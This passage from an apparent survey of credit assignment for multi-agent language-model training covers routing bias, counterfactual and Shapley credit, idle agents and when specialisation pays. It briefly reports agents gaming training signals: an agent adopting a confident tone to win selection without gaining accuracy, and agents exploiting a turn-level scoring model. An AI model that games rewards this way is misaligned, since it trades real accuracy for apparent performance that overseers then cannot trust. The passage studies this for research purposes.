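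The same holds for gradients. Let Uᵢ be the expected reward that arrives through agent i's answers. The router always picks somebody, so the system's expected reward J is the sum of all the Uᵢ. Ben-Gal and Tong show that winner-take-all follows the gradient of Uᵢ, which differs from the system's gradient by

∇ᵢUᵢ − ∇ᵢJ = −∇ᵢ Σⱼ Uⱼ (summed over all agents j other than i)

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's weights. The bias therefore equals the effect of agent i's training on the reward it takes from its competitors.

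Suppose agent 1 is right on 50% of questions and agent 2 on 70%. Agent 1 then picks up a confident tone that raises its chance of selection from 0.8 to 0.9 without making it more accurate. Its reward rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and agent 2's falls from 0.14 to 0.07. Winner-take-all reinforces the confident tone because agent 1's own reward rises, even though the system's accuracy drops from 54% to 52%. Equal division failed in the bar problem for the same reason.

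The bias disappears if the router ignores what the agents write, because an agent then cannot change its rivals' chances. In each of eight small systems for which Ben-Gal and Tong could compute the gradients exactly, winner-take-all ended below shared reward. They could not distinguish the bias from noise in their measurements on language models, so its size in practice is still unclear.

### Why one number per agent is not enough

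A search agent and a writing agent may each have a value of 0 alone but a value of 1 together. No fixed contributions for the two agents can add up to the value of every group, because each agent's value alone makes its contribution 0, while the pair's value requires the contributions to sum to 1. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that such fixed contributions exist only if agents never interact, meaning that each one adds the same amount whichever other agents are present.

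They therefore let an agent's contribution depend on the group S that it joins:

Δ(i | S) = v(S with i) − v(S)

where v is the value of a group. The searcher's contribution is 0 on its own and 1 when the writer is present. For a given v, these are the only contributions that always add up to the group's value, in whatever order its members join.

The value of a group also depends on what happens to the agents outside it. Under *removal*, designers delete those agents and run the rest of the system. Under *retention*, those agents stay in the system, and the group's value is averaged over the outputs they would typically write. Retention also works for a pipeline that would break if one agent were removed.

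### The same gradient with less noise

An agent can be trained with any signal that on average moves its weights in the direction that improves the system, and the shared reward already does this, so there is no need to work out the value of every group of agents. A *contribution signal* subtracts from the shared reward a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output, such as the reward the team would have earned without that agent. Like the baselines described earlier, this one does not change the expected gradient, even if it is a poor estimate, so a contribution signal can help only by reducing noise.

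Ben-Gal and Tong split the noise in an agent's gradient into three parts: one that no such baseline can remove, one that grows as the baseline moves away from the best possible one, and one that comes from the estimate or from the router's random choices. A contribution signal improves on shared reward only if it reduces the sum of the last two, so a poor estimate can do worse than shared reward.

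This happened in their first experiments, in which three small Llama models answered grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. To estimate an agent's contribution, they needed to know how the answers the router did not pick would have scored. A standard method predicts those scores and corrects the predictions using the one graded answer, dividing the correction by the probability that the router would pick that answer. As the router became more confident, some of these probabilities became very small, which made the corrections very large. The estimate was 1.9 times as noisy as shared reward early in training and 15.4 times as noisy later. Grading every answer would have given exact contributions with about 0.37 times the noise of shared reward.

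Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the modified signal had 0.73 times the noise of shared reward, but it did not lead to better training. Over seven runs, average accuracy rose by 3.3 points with the modified signal and 4.6 with shared reward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the division, the modified signal was 1.92 times as noisy as shared reward, which matters because many multi-agent systems use GRPO.

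Under shared reward, each agent's update depends partly on chance variation in the other agents' performance, so the noise should grow with team size. Ben-Gal and Tong therefore used teams of nine agents, with three left untrained and the other six in two sets of three identical copies. The copies in each set learned from the same answers and grades, but one used shared reward, one used winner-take-all and one used an estimate of its contribution. The router picked agents at random, which kept the division in the contribution estimate from producing extreme values and removed the bias in winner-take-all. The table gives the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

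| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |

At the three lower learning rates, the contribution estimate beat shared reward in 24 of 30 pairs of copies. It also tolerated larger steps. At a rate of 0.00002, four of the ten copies trained with shared reward ended more than 5 points below the untrained agent, and none of those trained with the contribution estimate did. With each signal at its best learning rate, the contribution estimate led by 5.5 points, though the plausible range is from almost zero to 20. It beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 pairs, too few to rule out chance.

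This is good evidence that reducing noise speeds up learning in a larger team. It provides little evidence about what roles agents learn, because the router ignored the answers and the agents never read each other's text. A signal with the same expected gradient as shared reward also doesn't favour a different division of labour on average, but it may still help agents reach a useful division before noise pushes them towards a different one.

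### Critics and value decomposition

Before language-model teams, researchers mostly estimated contributions with learned predictions. COMA, a method from 2018, trains a critic Q to predict the team's reward from the situation s and all the agents' actions. It then compares an agent's action with the average over the actions it could have taken, while the other agents' actions stay the same:

Aᵢ = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | s) · Q(s, a′, a₋ᵢ)

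The sum covers every action a′ available to agent i. In effect, COMA replaces the default action in a difference reward with the agent's average behaviour, and uses a prediction instead of a second run of the system. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that the method needs a list of possible actions. Such a list is practical for a game character with five moves, but not for a language model, which could write too many different messages to list.

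*Value decomposition* gives each agent its own value function, which rates that agent's actions, and trains the functions so that together they predict the team's reward. In VDN (value-decomposition networks), the team's value is the sum of the individual values:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_K

QMIX allows more complicated combinations of the agents' individual values, provided that the team's value never falls when an individual value rises. Each agent can then choose the action with the highest individual value, and together these choices maximise the predicted team value.

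This convenience depends on the strong assumption that an agent's ranking of its options stays the same whatever the other agents choose. Suppose two agents succeed only if they save their files in the same format. The better format for each depends on what the other chooses, so neither VDN nor QMIX can represent this reward when the agents choose at the same time. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* that such assumptions are hard to justify for language-model teams, since the same message can help in one context and do harm in another.

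### Rerunning the team from a saved point

A program can restore a transcript much more easily than a physical world. If it contains everything that affects the later steps, the program can return to any message, replace it and let the team finish again. C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Run the team and save the transcript before each message.
2. At a saved point, sample several alternative messages from the agent whose turn it is.
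3. Let the rest of the team continue from each alternative to the final answer, one or more times, and average the rewards.
4. Subtract the average reward of the other alternatives, and use the result as the advantage.

In the main experiment, a planner wrote two plans for each problem and a solver wrote four answers to each plan. Suppose three of the four answers are right under the first plan and one is right under the second. The first plan gets an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the second gets −0.5. Each of the solver's answers is compared only with the average of the other three for the same plan, so the wrong answer under the first plan gets 0 − 1 = −1 and the right answer under the second gets 1 − 0 = 1. Because a plan is scored on all four answers, one arithmetic mistake by the solver no longer removes all the credit for a good plan.

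Chen and colleagues call this credit exact, by which they mean that it has no systematic error. It still has sampling noise. With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the noise has variance

σ²n / (c(n − 1))

where σ² measures how much the reward varies between continuations of the same message. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, and measurements on teams with two to ten decision points stayed within about 10% of it.

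When C3 used four continuations per message, its ranking of alternative plans had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking based on 16 continuations. Two rankings based on 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so four continuations worked nearly as well as 16. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29, and it still scored lower than C3 when given four times as much data.

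The method works only if nothing outside the transcript affects what follows, apart from random events that can be resampled. A changed website or an unrecorded memory breaks this condition. Zhang proves that with hidden information, it may be impossible to tell from a transcript even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between two tools according to the unrecorded state of a server, and always succeeds. The transcripts would be identical whether the first tool works in both states and the second in only one, or the reverse.

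Even exact credit is of little use if an agent's message hardly affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of the first agent's messages into two halves and compared the message rankings from the two halves. Agreement between the rankings was 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. In the longer chain, the noise was roughly twice as large, but the variance of the true differences between messages was only about a twenty-fifth as large. The first of the ten agents only restated the problem, so it made little difference which restatement it gave.

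The table compares C3 with two other ways of training the two-agent team. The first results column comes from five training runs per method with answers limited to 512 tokens. The last two columns come from one run per method with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

| Training signal | MATH500, short limit | Average of four benchmarks, long limit | Training tokens, long limit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
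| None (starting model) | – | 63.0% | 0 |
| Learned critic (MAPPO) | 69.3% | 64.2% | 191.9 |
| One score for the whole run (MAGRPO) | 74.5% | 64.0% before it became unstable | 213.6 |
| C3 | 82.8% | 65.3% | 120.0 |

C3 was the most accurate method. It also generated the fewest tokens because it reused each plan. Two plans with four answers each make ten messages, whereas eight separate runs make 16. C3's 8-point lead on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, probably exaggerates the improvement in reasoning. With the longer token limit, the starting model scored 88.5% on the same problems and C3 raised this to 89.5%. Much of the larger gain may come from learning to finish within 512 tokens.

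### Removing one agent

Counterfactual credit policy optimization, or CCPO, makes a simpler comparison. Li and colleagues train a Thinker that writes out its reasoning and a Solver that uses it to answer. They also have the Solver answer without the Thinker, and give the Thinker the difference:

Thinker's credit = reward of the team − reward of the Solver alone

The second term is a valid baseline as long as the Solver's answer does not depend on what the Thinker has just written. The method can't treat the Solver the same way, because without the Solver there would be no answer. The Solver's reward therefore combines the team's result with the Solver's result when it works alone.

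Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not the value of its particular message. Suppose the Solver is right 60% of the time alone, 80% with message A and 70% with message B. CCPO gives A a credit of 0.2 and B a credit of 0.1. If both messages are equally likely, comparing each with their average gives 0.05 and −0.05. Both CCPO credits are therefore 0.15 higher, and Chen and colleagues prove that more sampling cannot remove this kind of offset.

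The objection matters if designers want to compare credit across agents, or to know whether a message was better than the agent's usual ones. It matters less for training. Both methods rate A above B by 0.1, and an offset that is the same for every message leaves the expected gradient unchanged, by Ben-Gal and Tong's argument about baselines, though it can still add noise. The full version of CCPO also reshapes and normalises the credits, steps that this argument does not cover.

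The measured gains are small and uneven. With GRPO, CCPO beat shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, another mathematics test, the difference ranged from a loss of 12.5 points to a gain of 15, but the test has only 40 questions, so these differences amount to five or six answers. With another optimiser, one model scored 87.0% on MATH500 with shared reward and 84.4% with CCPO. Li and colleagues report single runs and did not give the methods equal amounts of computation, and CCPO needs extra answers from the Solver alone. They also tried SEPO, which needs less computation and slightly adjusts the reward using the agents' ratings of themselves and each other, but its results were just as mixed.

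### Averaging over groups of agents

Removing one agent from the full team ignores what it would add to smaller groups. The Shapley value averages its contribution over every order in which the K agents could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] · Δ(i | S)

The sum covers every group S that does not contain agent i. The searcher and the writer each get ½, since each contributes 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second. Designers need the value of every group to calculate these shares. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and each group may need several runs because the outputs are random.

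A fair division of the reward is not necessarily a good training signal. In the bar problem, the Shapley value was the same as equal division, and equal division led the agents to overcrowd every night. That calculation removed absent agents from the team. When agents are removed, Ben-Gal and Tong guarantee the correct gradient only if the comparison is with the full team minus one agent. If the calculation instead averages over what absent agents would normally do, every contribution in the Shapley average has the correct expected gradient, and so does the average.

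Sampling reduces the computation needed. SHARP, a method that Zhang describes, samples groups of agents and combines a Shapley-style credit with the team's reward and a reward for using tools well. Its developers report average improvements of 23.7% over single-agent baselines and 14.1% over multi-agent ones. Because the reward combines three signals, these figures do not show how much the Shapley-style credit contributed. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the same idea to the successive actions of a single agent. Its estimator computes credits for all the actions from one sampled group of them, in time proportional to the length of the run. It was tested in small simulated environments, where trying different actions takes much less computation than having a language-model team write new answers.

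*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* proposes treating a team's successes and failures differently. When the team succeeds, the method divides the reward among the agents in proportion to their contributions, then among each agent's steps. When the team fails, the method finds the first error in the transcript and trains on a comparison between that step and a better one. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

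### Learning a local reward

C3 needs new continuations for every message it evaluates. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) uses such continuations to train a separate reward model for each component. These models can then rate many outputs without running the whole system. The method is meant for systems that mix language models with search tools and other programs.

To collect an example, Optimas runs the system up to one component and samples two outputs from it. It completes the run from each output several times and labels the one with the higher average system reward as better. The reward model r learns to score the better output, y⁺, above the worse one, y⁻, by minimising

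−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the component's input and σ is the sigmoid function. The resulting reward is local, because it depends only on what the component reads and writes, but the training ties it to the result of the whole system.

Optimas then picks one component and improves it against its local reward. It can train a model's weights with reinforcement learning, search over prompts, or choose among settings. It accepts the change only if the whole system scores better on a small validation set. Changing one component alters the value of the others' outputs, so Optimas then collects a few new comparisons and updates the reward models.

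Across five systems, with tasks ranging from product recommendation to writing code, Optimas beat the best competing method by a relative 11.92% on average, with improvements from 1.8% to 22.1%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, it raised the score from 33.8 to 50.5, compared with 44.9 for the best alternative. Optimas used about 710 full system runs per task, while the two main competing methods used about 800. Many of the improvements came from changes to prompts and settings, so the results do not show how much local rewards help when only weights are trained.

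The learned rewards ranked 78% of pairs correctly on average, from 65% on medical questions to 91% on code. A general-purpose language model judging the same outputs did no better than chance. In two further tests, Wu and colleagues optimised a component with reward models of varying accuracy, and the more accurate ones usually led to better systems. One reward model had learned to favour short answers, which suited HotpotQA because its scoring penalises unnecessary words. This also shows how a component's role may shift towards what the final score rewards.

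Wu and colleagues prove that the process reaches a point where changing any one component cannot improve the system, though changing two at once still might. The proof assumes that the rewards are perfectly aligned and that each component has a single best setting for any fixed choice of the others. In practice, the rewards are imperfect predictions, like those of the critic that did poorly against C3. Checking each change against the system's own score limits the damage from bad predictions.

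### Whether finer credit is worth its cost

Some teams improve without separate estimates of each agent's contribution. The nine-agent Avalon-M1 teams described earlier made clear gains with one shared advantage, and neither CCPO nor the three-agent routing experiment gives a strong reason to use a more elaborate method. Corrections that need less computation may capture part of the benefit. Dr. MAS, another method in Zhang's survey, needs no extra runs. It compares each agent's rewards with that agent's own average and spread instead of the whole team's. It reportedly gained 5.6% on mathematics tasks and trained stably where ordinary multi-agent GRPO became unstable.

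C3 is the best evidence on the other side, since it improved accuracy while generating fewer tokens. The saving depends on when the important decisions occur. Rerunning a team from its last message means generating one message, while rerunning a ten-agent chain from the start means generating almost a full run. With a total budget of eight continuations and five decisions, an even split gives fewer than two alternatives per decision, which is too few to compare.

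Zhang warns that assigning credit more finely takes more resources and is not always more accurate, and that results from different papers cannot settle whether it helps because the models, tasks and budgets differ. Only nine of the 27 papers on agents in the survey's detailed audit reported repeated training runs, which is a serious gap when many claimed gains are a few points. A fair test would keep the model, data, optimiser and total computation the same and vary only the credit method. C3's main comparison comes close, but it covers one small model on mathematics problems.

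For a small team whose final result is easy to grade reliably, collecting more samples with a shared reward is probably the better first step. Detailed credit makes more sense when many agents add noise to each other's rewards, or when a long, compute-intensive run contains a few decisions that matter. Contributions also don't all need to be evaluated equally often. Ben-Gal and Tong derive a rule that allocates more evaluations where the current estimate is poor, the agent's weights are sensitive to it and a rerun takes little compute. In a test on saved answers, with enough compute to check a quarter of the contributions, the rule left 24% as much error as uniform checking. They did not use it in training, so we don't yet know whether it would also produce better agents.

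## Why some agents in a team stop contributing

When agents share a reward, an agent receives the same amount whether it helps or leaves all the work to its partner. An agent that contributes little but still receives the team's reward is an *idle agent*, or "lazy agent" in the literature.

An agent rewarded for a partner's success becomes idle only if something else makes idleness look better than taking part, often the agent's own early mistakes. The reward alone is not enough, because if nothing the agent does affects the result, its expected policy gradient is zero and training pushes it neither towards idleness nor away from it.

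### Early reports from simulated games

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever et al., 2017), which introduced VDN, illustrates the problem with two soccer players who share a reward for goals. If the better player scores with 40% of shots and the weaker one with 10%, the team's expected reward falls from 0.4 to 0.1 each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, so training makes it shoot less. This is the right choice at their current skill levels, but it also gives the weaker player less practice, even if that player could have become the better scorer. Routers deprive weak experts of training in much the same way. A contribution signal would not remove the pressure to shoot less, because on average it pushes the agent in the same direction as the shared reward.

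Hausknecht's thesis *Cooperation and communication in multiagent deep reinforcement learning* (2016) argues that agents with shared weights learn similar behaviour, which can lead to cooperation. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement*, a later paper on simulated soccer, reports that Hausknecht's two separately learning attackers, playing against one defender, ended up scoring single-handedly and unreliably.

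All the agents in a team can stop contributing if success requires everyone. Suppose two agents earn 1 for lifting a box together, −1 if only one of them lifts and 0 if neither does. If each agent lifts 20% of the time, lifting earns an average of −0.6 and standing by earns −0.2. Both agents then learn to stand by, although lifting together would be best. *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation* (2023) analyses this kind of failure in value-decomposition methods.

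### A planner that does the solver's work

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found idle agents in a multi-turn version of Wan and colleagues' planner-and-solver system. The planner sets the next step and the solver carries it out, repeating until the planner ends the exchange and the solver gives the answer. Both agents use the same weights with different prompts. Training computes a single advantage from the answer's correctness and applies it to every turn.

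In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2520. The solver's reply was blank. The planner then ended the exchange, and the solver gave 2520 as the answer, twice the correct number. Since the planner had already done the calculation, the solver's only useful contribution would have been to check it.

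Zhang and colleagues measured idleness by blocking the model's attention to one message at a time and comparing the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. They scored the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, so a low score means the message had little effect on the next one.

| Team (7-billion-parameter model) | MATH500 | Solver's influence |
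|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% | Substantial |
| Ordinary joint training | 74.4% | Much lower than the planner's |
| Joint training, with prompts against trivial replies | 75.6% | Higher, but still below the untrained team's |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4% | Grew during training |

The revised prompts told the solver never to leave a reply blank and the planner not to calculate the final answer. They helped only a little.

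The influence measurements are stronger evidence than the scores. During ordinary joint training, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The first three scores differ by at most six of the 500 problems, which could easily be chance. Joint training raised the team's average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 55.1%, so the second agent brought no benefit.

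Influence doesn't measure usefulness, though. A misleading message can be very influential. A correct summary of the planner's message can have almost no influence because the original is still visible. A checker that approves most solutions may also look idle on average, even if its rare objections are valuable.

### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the training rule. To keep runs with many turns from dominating, Wan and colleagues divide each run's loss by its number of turns, T. The push on a single message is then

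(advantage / T) · ∇ log π(message | conversation so far)

Suppose that at some point in a conversation, one possible message leads to a run of two turns and another to a run of four. The table shows the factor that multiplies each message's gradient.

| Result | Advantage | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

If both runs succeed, training gives twice as much reinforcement to the message that led to the shorter run. Runs where the solver sends a blank reply are often short, so training could reinforce blank replies.

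Zhang and colleagues claim that the bias also holds when both runs fail, because the shorter one is "penalized less", but their formula implies the opposite. They prove that the shorter run usually has the larger gradient, and when the advantage is negative, a larger gradient means a larger penalty. In the table, the message that led to the short failure gets −0.50, while the one that led to the long failure gets −0.25. Zhang and colleagues also mention a similar result for single answers, where dividing by length favours short correct answers and unnecessarily long incorrect ones.

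The two effects can cancel out. If half the runs on a question succeed, GRPO's advantages are exactly +1 and −1. If short and long runs are also equally accurate, the average push on each opening message is zero, so the division favours neither.

A preference can still arise later in the conversation. Suppose the discussion has gone well and either message would lead to a correct answer 75% of the time. The average advantage is +0.5, which after division becomes +0.25 for the message leading to the short run and +0.125 for the one leading to the longer run. If the discussion has gone badly and only 25% of continuations succeed, the values are −0.25 and −0.125, which favours the longer run. The division therefore encourages agents to finish quickly when they are doing better than usual on a question and to keep talking when they are doing worse. This bias differs from the general preference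 for short exchanges that Zhang and colleagues describe.

They do report that in the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than other runs. This fits their explanation, but the cause may also be that a planner which has already solved the problem gives the solver less to do and ends the exchange sooner. The planner can solve problems alone because it is the same model as the solver. The planner also decides when to stop. In the survey of team training mentioned earlier, Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains this decision.

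### Three changes to the training

Zhang and colleagues' method, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by T and adds two signals to the advantage, each with a weight of 0.1.

One signal rewards influence, which the method measures by removing a message from the transcript and checking how much less likely the next message becomes. If the next message had a probability of 0.2 with the earlier message and 0.05 without it, the influence is log(0.2) − log(0.05), or about 1.39. Because one transcript gives a noisy estimate, the method averages over messages with nearly the same meaning from other existing runs. The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would penalise influential messages, but this is probably a misprint.

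The other signal helps the solver recover from its own mistakes. Once the solver contributes more, conversations get longer, and language models often stick to assumptions they made early on. Dr. MAMR therefore lets the solver discard its previous replies and start again from the planner's instructions. To score a restart, the method hides the solver's earlier replies and measures how the probability of the final answer changes. The restart earns +1 if a correct answer becomes more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases.

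Zhang and colleagues then removed one change at a time:

| Version | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 50.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| Dr. MAMR | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| With division by T restored | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| Without the influence reward | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| Without restarts | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

All three changes seem to help, and the influence reward helps most. But the table shows accuracy, not influence, so it does not prove that restoring the division made the solver idle again. Dropping the division also makes updates larger, especially for long runs, which could itself affect accuracy. The full method also began with supervised training on examples of restarts, because the base model rarely restarted by itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped write these examples by inserting faulty reasoning followed by a restart.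 Some of the improvement may come from this extra data.

Training was also more stable with Dr. MAMR. The 7-billion-parameter model's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps of ordinary joint training, but kept improving with Dr. MAMR. A 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after only 20 steps of ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using a separate model to score each turn, but training collapsed after 30 steps. They attribute this to the agents exploiting the scoring model. But according to the paper, they added the scores to the ratio that limits the size of updates rather than to the advantage, so the experiment is a poor test of whether rewards for individual turns can prevent idleness.

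### When unstable training drives an agent out

An agent can also stop contributing because its updates become too large. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a team that answers questions using a search engine. A verifier decides whether the team has enough information. If it does, an answer agent writes the reply. Otherwise, the verifier calls a search agent. All three agents learn from whether the final answer is correct.

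GRPO calculates advantages using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of rewards across all runs on a question, but the rewards may be quite different in the runs where a particular agent acts. Suppose four of five runs succeed, so that μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.4, and the search agent acts once in the failed run and once in a successful one. Its advantages are −2 and +0.5, so the failure has four times the magnitude of the success, although half of the agent's searches led to a correct answer.

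Feng and colleagues show that the agent's average squared gradient grows by roughly the factor

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over the messages of agent k. In the example, the factor is about 2.1. As mentioned earlier, Dr. MAS uses each agent's own statistics:

Aₖ = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

This gives the search agent advantages of −1 and +1 and reduces the factor to 1.

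When a team of 7-billion-parameter models with separate weights was trained with ordinary GRPO, the search agent's gradients spiked until the calculation broke down, and the team learned never to search. It averaged 28.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 42.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO and 43.8% for the team trained with Dr. MAS. Feng and colleagues attribute the loss of searching to the large gradients. A likely explanation is that oversized updates damaged the search agent, and the verifier then learned that calling it did not help. The weaker soccer player stopped shooting for a similar reason.

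Normalizing only the mean reward for each agent gave 39.1%, and normalizing only the standard deviation gave 42.9%. Differences in the spread of rewards therefore seem to have hurt performance more than differences in average reward.

This one collapse also accounts for most of the reported improvement on search tasks. Feng and colleagues report an average gain of 15.2%, in relative terms, across four combinations of model size and shared or separate weights. Without the collapsed team, the gain would be about 5%, similar to the gain on mathematics. Dr. MAS therefore mainly protects against unstable training. It doesn't estimate what each agent contributed, and Feng and colleagues say it leaves credit assignment unsolved. It also doesn't correct for the number of turns, so it would not remove the bias that Dr. MAMR targets.

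### When one agent is enough

Sometimes an agent is idle because the team doesn't need it. With a 14-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues' single agent scored 80.6% on MATH500 and 94.5% on GSM8K, while the repaired team scored 80.4% and 93.7%. On these tests, the second agent added messages without improving accuracy. It helped on the harder OlympiadBench, where the team scored 57.0% and the single agent 48.2%. A solver that stayed idle on easy problems and took part in hard ones would therefore be working well.

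An agent may also help its team most by leaving a particular job to a partner. In a game that Sunehag and colleagues call Checkers, one player earns the team 10 points for each apple it eats and the other earns only 1. The second player should leave the apples to the first and clear a path to them by eating the lemons in the way, even though the team loses a point for each one. Someone who counted only apples would wrongly conclude that the second player was idle.

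Removing an agent and checking whether the score falls is therefore a useful but insufficient test. Feng and colleagues' collapsed team never called its search agent, so removing that agent would not have lowered the score. Yet a properly trained search agent was worth almost 16 points to the same team. Designers also need to test whether a version of the team in which the agent does take part performs better with a similar amount of computation. If it doesn't, they can remove the agent and save the computation.

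## Which team rewards favour specialists

Whether a team needs a second agent depends partly on how the system objective combines the agents' work. Under some rewards, a team does best only if its members behave differently. Under others, identical agents can earn just as much, so dividing the work brings no benefit. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, work out what separates the two cases for agents with equal abilities. (If one robot is faster than another, dividing the work may pay for that reason alone.)

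A team trained with a reward that favours specialists may still contain none. The agents' networks must also be able to behave differently from one another, and they must learn to do so during training.

### Efforts, task scores and the team reward

In the model, each of N agents has one unit of effort to divide among M tasks, and rᵢⱼ is the effort that agent i puts into task j. An inner rule T turns the efforts on a task into a score for that task. An outer rule U then turns the task scores into a reward R for the whole team:

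Tⱼ = T(r₁ⱼ, …, r_Nⱼ)

R = U(T₁, …, T_M)

Both rules treat all their inputs alike, and neither gives a lower result when an input rises. The *heterogeneity gain* is

ΔR = R_het − R_hom

where R_het is the best reward the team can get if each agent chooses its own division of effort, and R_hom is the best it can get if all agents must choose the same one. The gain is never negative, because agents that are free to differ can also choose to be the same.

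Suppose two agents have to search two rooms. One searcher per room is enough, so the inner rule scores each room by the maximum effort either agent spends on it. The team must not neglect either room, so the outer rule sets the reward to the minimum of the two scores. If both agents spend a share c of their effort on the first room and 1 − c on the second, the scores are c and 1 − c, and the reward is at most ½. If each agent takes one room, both scores and the reward are 1. The heterogeneity gain is therefore ½. With M tasks and at least M agents, it is 1 − 1/M.

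If the inner rule is instead the minimum, each task's score is set by the agent that puts the least effort into it, as when two people carry a table. If each agent specialises in one task, each task has an agent that contributes nothing, and the reward is 0. If both agents split their effort equally, the reward is ½. No other division does better, because the two scores cannot add up to more than one agent's total effort, which is 1, so the gain is zero.

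### The curvature theorems

The general result depends on whether a rule gives a higher value to equal or unequal inputs with the same total. One set of inputs is more unequal than another if moving amounts from its larger inputs to its smaller ones can produce the other set. A function is *Schur-convex* if it never falls when its inputs become more unequal, and *strictly* Schur-convex if it always rises. It is *Schur-concave* if it never rises when its inputs become more unequal. The sum of squares is Schur-convex, since it gives 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and only ½ for (½, ½). The sum of square roots is Schur-concave, since it gives 1 and 1.41 for the same inputs. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the mean is both, because it depends only on the total.

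Amir and colleagues prove three theorems about teams of two or more agents that can divide their effort freely among two or more tasks.

1. If every inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and the outer rule rises whenever any task score rises, the gain is positive, unless the only best choice for identical agents is to put all their effort into a single task.
2. If every inner rule is Schur-concave, the gain is zero, whatever the outer rule.
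3. If the outer rule is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero, provided that task scores are never negative, a task with no effort scores zero, and the scores always add up to the same total when agents use all their effort.

The proof of the first theorem starts from the best identical team and keeps the total effort on each task the same, but concentrates it in fewer agents. No task score falls and at least one rises, so the reward rises. To see why the theorem needs its exception, suppose that two agents work on two tasks, each score is the sum of the squared efforts, and the reward is the sum of the scores. Two agents on the same task earn 2, and no other arrangement earns more. If the reward is instead the sum of the square roots of the scores, identical agents earn 1.41 however they divide their effort, and agents that specialise in different tasks earn 2.

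The proof of the second theorem gives every agent the team's average effort on each task, which cannot lower a Schur-concave score. The theorem covers any score that depends only on total effort. In the Colonel Blotto game, for instance, commanders distribute troops over several battlefields, and the side with more troops on a battlefield wins it. Two commanders who each send half an army to a battlefield do as well there as one who sends a whole army, so a team of commanders gains nothing by specialising.

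In the third theorem, the best result puts the whole score into one task, which identical agents can achieve by all working on that task. The condition of a constant total is demanding, since it holds when each score is the average effort on a task but not when it is the maximum effort.

The first theorem does not cover the two-room example, because the minimum does not rise when only the higher score rises. Amir and colleagues therefore calculate the gain separately for all nine combinations of minimum, mean and maximum. When agents can divide their effort between tasks, the gain is positive only if the inner rule is the maximum and the outer rule is the minimum or the mean. Specialists therefore have the advantage when each task needs one committed agent and the team needs several tasks done.

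If each agent must choose a single task, a third combination, with the mean inside and the minimum outside, has a positive gain. Identical agents then all choose the same task and leave the others at zero, whereas they could cover every task if they could divide their effort.

### Tests with trained teams

To test these predictions, Amir and colleagues trained teams with a *shared policy* (one set of weights for all agents) and teams with *isolated policies* (separate weights for each agent). They measured the gain as the difference in reward between the two kinds of team.

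The first experiment used a one-step game in which agents observe nothing and only choose their efforts. With four agents, four tasks and each agent limited to one task, the measured gains equalled the predicted gains of 0.25, 0.75 and 1. When agents could divide their effort among tasks, the theory predicted a gain of 0.75 for both combinations that favour specialists, and the trained teams achieved 0.69 and 0.72.

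The other tests used simulated bodies that have to move. In goal capture, agents steer towards goals, and their effort on a goal depends on how close they are to it. In tag, two chasers pursue two scripted runners, and a chaser's effort on a runner is 0 until it catches that runner and 1 afterwards. In football, the two tasks are attending to the ball and blocking an opponent, and the reward also includes ordinary football terms that do not fit the theory. The table shows average gains, which are on different scales in different games.

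| Outer rule, inner rule | Does the theory predict a gain? | Goal capture | Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum | Yes | 0.21 | 3.47 | 1.76 |
| Mean, maximum | Yes | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.18 |
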